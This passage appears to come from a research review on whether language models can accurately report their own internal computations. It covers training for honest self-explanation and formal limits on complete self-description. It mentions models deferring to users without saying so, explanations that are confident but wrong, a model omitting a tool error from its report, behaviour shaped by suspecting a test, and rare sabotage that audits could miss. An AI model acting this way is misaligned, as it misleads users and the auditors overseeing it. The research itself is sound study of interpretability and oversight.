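In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which their husband had been saving, and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model treated the matter as minor in its reasoning and agreed with the user. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The training only discourages the model from deferring without saying so. It may also have changed the process, since the model now states its own view before deferring.

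The improvement carried over to new cues of a similar kind, but not to cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored the second model by combining its detection rate with its rate of correct all-clears:

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}.$$

For Qwen3-235B, training raised this score from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Training on more general changes to the question raised prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. The models may therefore have learned to mention certain kinds of cue without becoming much better at explaining themselves in general.

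### Training models to explain their own computations

Training can also use measurements of a model's internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question: what kinds of text activate a feature in the residual stream, what would happen if researchers replaced part of the model's internal state, and how the model's answer would change without a hint. For the first kind, the correct answers came from existing automated descriptions of the features.

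For the replacement question, the researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but replaced its activations at one token in a group of layers with those from "Rome is the capital of". The model's next word might change from "France" to "Italy" or stay the same, depending on the token and the layers. The explaining model received the replacement vector and had to predict the outcome. This is closer to explaining a computation than the hint question is, because the correct answer depends on which internal states affect the output.

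The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right on questions that weren't in the training data.

| Question | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an activation | 5.0% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Removing a hint | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |

Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence of privileged access, but their results on features suggest that similarity between models explains much of that lead. A trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 at describing its own features. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Song and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which a closely related model does as well as the model itself.

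Although the researchers trained Llama only on single features, it also described complete activations better than the methods they compared it with. But they trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so the results don't show whether learning to answer one kind helps with another.

### When the model changes during training

Training a model to explain its behaviour also changes the model, so it might learn to explain its old behaviour instead of its new behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on explanations that described only its original behaviour. A penalty discouraged changes in its ordinary answers, but they still changed. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour in 79% of cases for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements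 and 63% for refusals.

Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations have to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. In one experiment, the effect appeared when at least 70% of those explanations matched the model's current behaviour and disappeared at 60%. Another experiment, which varied the speed of training, didn't fit this account, so other factors probably matter too.

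They also tested whether the answer and the explanation share computation. They replaced activations at many layers and positions and measured how much each replacement shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanation draws on the process that produces the answer. But some correlation is expected, because the request for an explanation contains the original question, and the model can work out its answer again while reading the request.

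In a further test, the researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions full of invented words, without explanations. It correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answers to 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions. It could therefore explain behaviour it had only just acquired, but the questions had the same format as before, with a hint to remove.

### Carrying over to untrained questions

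Karvonen and colleagues used a much wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent look for odd responses to real users' requests and change one part of the prompt at a time to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses about a short piece of code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

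The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions and trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given change would affect their own behaviour. Both improved substantially on new cases and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same transcripts. They also improved on questions with planted hints, which they had not been trained on.

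Other models were trained on written explanations of the same behaviour, with mixed results. The table shows results for one kind of hint, in which a user gave their own opinion before asking for a moral judgement. The opinion had changed the model's answer in half the cases, and in the rest the model would have agreed with the user anyway. The last column converts the two rates into bits of information about whether the opinion changed the answer, where the maximum is 1 bit.

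| Question and respondent | Cites the opinion when it mattered | Cites it when it didn't | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would it change?": Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| "Would it change?": Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 0.44 bits |
| "Would it change?": Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 0.25 bits |
| "Why?": Qwen3-8B, trained | 84% | 82% | 0 bits |
| "Why?": Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
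| "Why?": Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 61% | 31% | 0.07 bits |
| "Why?": Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

When Opus 4.8 explained the larger Qwen model's answers, it always attributed them to the user's opinion. It was right in every case where the opinion had mattered, but its explanations didn't distinguish those cases from the others. A constant answer can also be arbitrary. The untrained Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that its response would change when asked with Karvonen and colleagues' wording, but it predicted a change only 8.6% of the time on Li and colleagues' questions about hints.

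Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had used the same pair of models on the narrower hint task and found an advantage for models reporting on themselves. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that a model has to learn its general habits before it can use any inside information, and that learning them takes more data when the behaviour is more varied.

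They also tested whether the written explanations helped other models predict what the trained model would do after a change to the prompt. Weak predictors did better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse than with the transcript alone, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. An auditor who can change the prompt and run the model again can catch such errors, but there may be no change that would show whether an unstated suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour.

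## Whether any self-report could be complete

An auditor who can't test a model's explanation might hope for a complete one, but whether that is possible depends on what the explanation would have to contain. Suppose a model answers "8" to the web-spinning prompt and then reports, "The animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs." That report could be complete by one standard but far from complete by another.

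### Four standards of completeness

A report is predictively complete for a list of questions if it settles how the model would behave on each of them. If $R(x)$ is the report that a state $x$ produces and $q(x)$ is the answer to a question about that state, then for every question on the list

$$R(x) = R(y) \implies q(x) = q(y).$$

The spider report leads a reader to predict that the model would answer "6" if researchers swapped its representation of a spider for that of an ant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did answer "6" after that swap. But the report doesn't show how confident the model was in "8", because a model that gave "8" a probability of 60% could have written the same sentence as one that gave it 99%.

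A report is identifying if only one state could have produced it:

$$R(x) = R(y) \implies x = y.$$

The spider report fails this test because it fits an enormous number of states. If the model also quoted the prompt, a reader with the weights could recompute the state exactly, then run the model forward to answer any question about what it would do next. The quotation alone would be enough, even though the prompt doesn't mention a spider.

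A causally complete report lists the internal steps that led to the answer, and changing any of them has the effect the report implies. The swap with "ant" supports the step from "spider" to "8". But the report doesn't explain how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider". It would also leave out any direct association between webs and the number eight, like the direct route to "Austin" that Lindsey and colleagues found in the Dallas example.

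An exhaustive report would describe a model's states and causal steps at every level of detail, from concepts down to single multiplications. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the 8-billion-parameter Ministral performs about 180 billion on an eleven-token prompt. If each result took one token to report, the report would be about 180 billion tokens long.

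Even this list is open-ended, because "every level" has no natural upper limit. Specifying one arbitrary yes-or-no distinction among the possible values of a single Ministral activation takes one bit per value, or $2^{65{,}536}$ bits. An exhaustive report could skip the distinctions that the model doesn't use, as Pierucci and colleagues do, but nobody has a list of the distinctions that are used for any large model.

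### The report adds states of its own

A model produces new internal states as it writes a report. Each token the Ministral model writes adds 34 × 4,096 new numbers, or about 2.2 million bits, while the token carries at most 17 bits. A model that tried to report everything it had computed, including what it computed while writing, would therefore fall further behind with every token. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* falls behind in a similar way, because he takes a year to write about the first day of his life.

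Writing a report creates new internal states, which a complete report would also have to cover. The simplest solution is to limit the report to the states up to the end of the prompt. Later tokens can't change those states, so the report can be as long as necessary. It would leave out the states involved in writing it, but few people would want those included.

The argument also applies only to reports that state everything explicitly. A reader who has the weights and the full transcript can recompute the states behind every word, including the last. By the identifying standard, the transcript therefore already covers the computation that produced it, whatever the text is about.

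### Measuring a system from inside

A more general argument comes from physics. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system changes.

Suppose a machine consists of three on-off switches, and one of them serves as a record of the whole machine. The machine has eight possible states and the record has two, so each setting of the record matches four different states. If two switches serve as the record, each setting matches two states. Using all three removes the ambiguity, but then the record is the whole machine.

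*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in these terms. An observer can't tell two states of the whole system apart if the part that makes up the observer is identical in both. At least one such pair always exists, because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

The theorem assumes that the observer is only part of the system it measures and that its conclusions depend only on its own state. It also concerns the state of the whole system at the moment the observer holds the record of its measurement. These assumptions fit a model that has to report its entire current memory at one instant, including the activations it is using to make the report.

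Arguments that no system can fully describe its own state don't apply to a model that describes the activation it held at the word "is" several hundred tokens ago. The report is not part of that activation, and a long enough text could list all its values. The arguments don't apply because the part of memory being described is separate from the part doing the describing. Describing a past state isn't enough by itself to avoid them. If a whole system's past can be worked out from its present, then two present states that an observer can't tell apart have different pasts, and the observer can't tell those apart either.

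In some settings, the past is easier to learn about. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) studies observers made of the same classical particles as the objects they measure. An observer learns about an object by interacting with it, which leaves a record in the observer but can also disturb the object. The paper finds tighter limits on what the record reveals about the object's state after the interaction than about its state before. Some observers could learn at most half of the object's variables, even when their complete physical state served as the record.

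These observers measure outside objects, so the result is only an analogy for a model describing itself. The disturbance also has no counterpart here, since a computer can copy a stored number without changing it. But one of their assumptions carries over well, which is that a record determines what an observer knows only if the observer also knows how the interaction worked and what state the measuring equipment started in. Similarly, a quoted prompt is of little use to a reader who doesn't have the model's weights.

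Adding a component to watch the part that does the reporting may not make a self-report complete. The same group's *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) considered a similar fix for an observer whose measurements are spoiled by its own unknown momentum. Measuring that momentum with another part of the observer only moves the uncertainty to the new part's momentum.

Breuer's framework also faces a philosophical objection, because it treats each statement about a system as the set of states in which it is true. *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem* (2018) points out that all statements true in no state would then be the same statement. The framework is adequate for asking whether a report identifies a state, but too coarse for asking whether a report explains one, since two sentences can be true in exactly the same states and still point to different causes.

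### What a model can't read about itself

A model's weights determine how it processes its input, but its layers receive only tokens and the vectors computed from them, not the weights themselves. The model also has only indirect access to its own earlier activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, each attention layer gives later tokens access to 2,048 numbers calculated from the 4,096 at an earlier position, though other layers pass on more information about that position. The model could in principle write a report of any length about those 4,096 values, but it may not be able to retrieve them all.

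In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue that no added component could make a system's self-report complete. According to their theorem, any process a system uses to measure something reads fewer bits than are needed to specify the process itself, so it can't determine its own full behaviour or that of the system's other components. They note that the classical version follows from a theorem by Edward Moore, which shows that no finite series of tests can establish what a black box computes. For example, a chatbot might answer normally except after one particular 20-token phrase, which ordinary testing would almost certainly never include.

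The conclusion that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory" goes further than Moore's theorem, because a report can leave out most of a system and still be true about what it includes. The theorem also assumes that nobody can inspect the system's internals, whereas a model's weights are stored in a file and can be read directly.

A system can even describe itself completely without opening anything. Programmers have long written programs that print their own source code. The trick works in English too:

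> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it. The quoted part is used twice, once as text to copy and once as text to quote, so the instruction doesn't need to contain an endless series of smaller copies of itself.

This shows that complete self-description involves no contradiction, but not that a trained model could do it. A self-printing program works because its author designed it to, whereas training does not push a model to store a copy of its own weights. The Ministral model would also need at least 7.5 billion tokens to list its weights.

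A more realistic method is to give the model its weights as a file. A model that can run programs could then run a copy of itself on the earlier prompt, record all the activations and describe them at any length. Such a report could be exact, but it would not be introspection, because the model would be using the same method as an outside researcher. The researcher could do this without the model's help, and would have good reason to if they doubted its honesty.

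Fields and colleagues anticipate part of this reply by citing Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine everything a program does from its code. But the theorem covers programs that can take inputs of any length and run forever. A language model with a fixed context window has a finite number of possible prompts and does a limited amount of computation per token, so trying every prompt would eventually answer any question about its next-token predictions. The enormous number of prompts makes this impractical, but a report that is predictively complete for a modest list of questions doesn't face that obstacle.

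### The question a self-report must get wrong

A self-report cannot answer every possible question correctly. Suppose a model must answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", and if it answers "yes", the correct answer was "no". This is true however intelligent the model is and however much access it has to its internals.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, gives a general argument that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. An observer records each observation by ending up in a state that indicates "yes" or "no". To observe perfectly that its own indicator shows "no", it would have to indicate "yes" exactly when it indicates "no", which is impossible. A second observer could check the first one's indicator, but would face the same problem with its own. *Constraints on physical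 reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) derives related limits on observation, prediction, recall and control by extending the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans are liars.

The paradox matters very little to an auditor. It affects only questions about the answer the model is giving at that moment, and another model or a person can answer those. It rules out a self-report that is right about everything, but an auditor doesn't need one to learn whether a model suspected a test.

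### When leaving things out does no harm

Completeness may also be the wrong goal. A log of 180 billion arithmetic operations would contain the whole computation, but a person couldn't understand the computation by reading it. Explanations help people partly because they omit most of what happened, so it is more useful to ask which details a self-report can safely omit.

Under the condition for predictive completeness, an omission from a report is harmless for a given question if the answer is the same for every state that would produce that report. For example, a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees is precise enough for choosing a jumper but not for treating a fever.

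Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that its tool had returned 492. It could have given the same report if the tool had worked. The omission does no harm to a user who only wants the correct sum, but it hides the tool's error from a user who is testing the tool.

To test whether a report omits something that affects behaviour, researchers could collect pairs of states that produce the same report and compare the model's behaviour in the two states. If the model behaved the same way in both states of all 300 randomly chosen pairs, researchers could be about 95% confident that its behaviour differs in fewer than 1% of such pairs. That would be reassuring about ordinary use, but much less so for an auditor looking for a rare state, such as one that leads the model to sabotage its work once in a hundred thousand conversations.

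The comparison also has to run for long enough, because two states can lead to the same next sentence and diverge later. In LLaMA-2-7B, for example, a hidden vector left the first sentence of an answer identical and changed what followed. A model that writes its own report also selects what to omit. An auditor who doubts the model's motives can't rely on that selection, which is a reason to state the questions beforehand.

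### Whether there is one process to report

A causally complete report seems to require a fact about which process produced the answer. There is such a fact about the individual arithmetic operations, but by an explanation people usually mean an account of higher-level steps, and several such accounts may fit equally well.

A tiny network has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. One internal unit computes $u = a + b$, and another computes $v$, the amount by which $u$ exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. The output is $u - 2v$.

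| $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network does logic. The unit $u$ detects that at least one input is on, $v$ detects that both are, and the output is on if exactly one input is. Another explanation is that the network adds in binary, where 1 + 1 is written 10. On this account, $u$ is the sum, $v$ is the carried 1, and the output is the last digit.

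Both accounts match every row of the table. They also correctly predict whether the output will be above zero after an intervention that sets $u$ and $v$ to any combination of values from the table.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and three co-authors systematically searched small networks for this kind of ambiguity, using logical functions like the one above. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed a causal test against the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place. The networks had to be tiny for such a thorough search, so the results don't show how many rival explanations a large language model would have. A richer task might rule out more of them, but a larger network also has many more parts where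 one could be found.

The tools researchers use to divide a network into parts add to the problem. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments with sparse autoencoders in which the features depended considerably on the training setup. Some features tracked something recognizable in the input but had little effect on the computation.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the model. This is reasonable as long as they know where the predictions hold. Even by this standard, an explanation of the tiny network that mentioned only $a$ would be wrong, since changing $b$ changes the output.

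Explanations that agree on every familiar input can also make different predictions on a new one. If the inputs to the tiny network are 2 and 0, the logical account wrongly predicts that the output will be on, because only one input is, while the binary account correctly predicts 0, the last digit of binary 10. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the logical account correctly predicts that the output won't be above zero, while the binary account predicts 1, the last digit of binary 11, but the output is −1. Someone who had tested only zeros and ones could have accepted either explanation without learning that each fails on one of these inputs.
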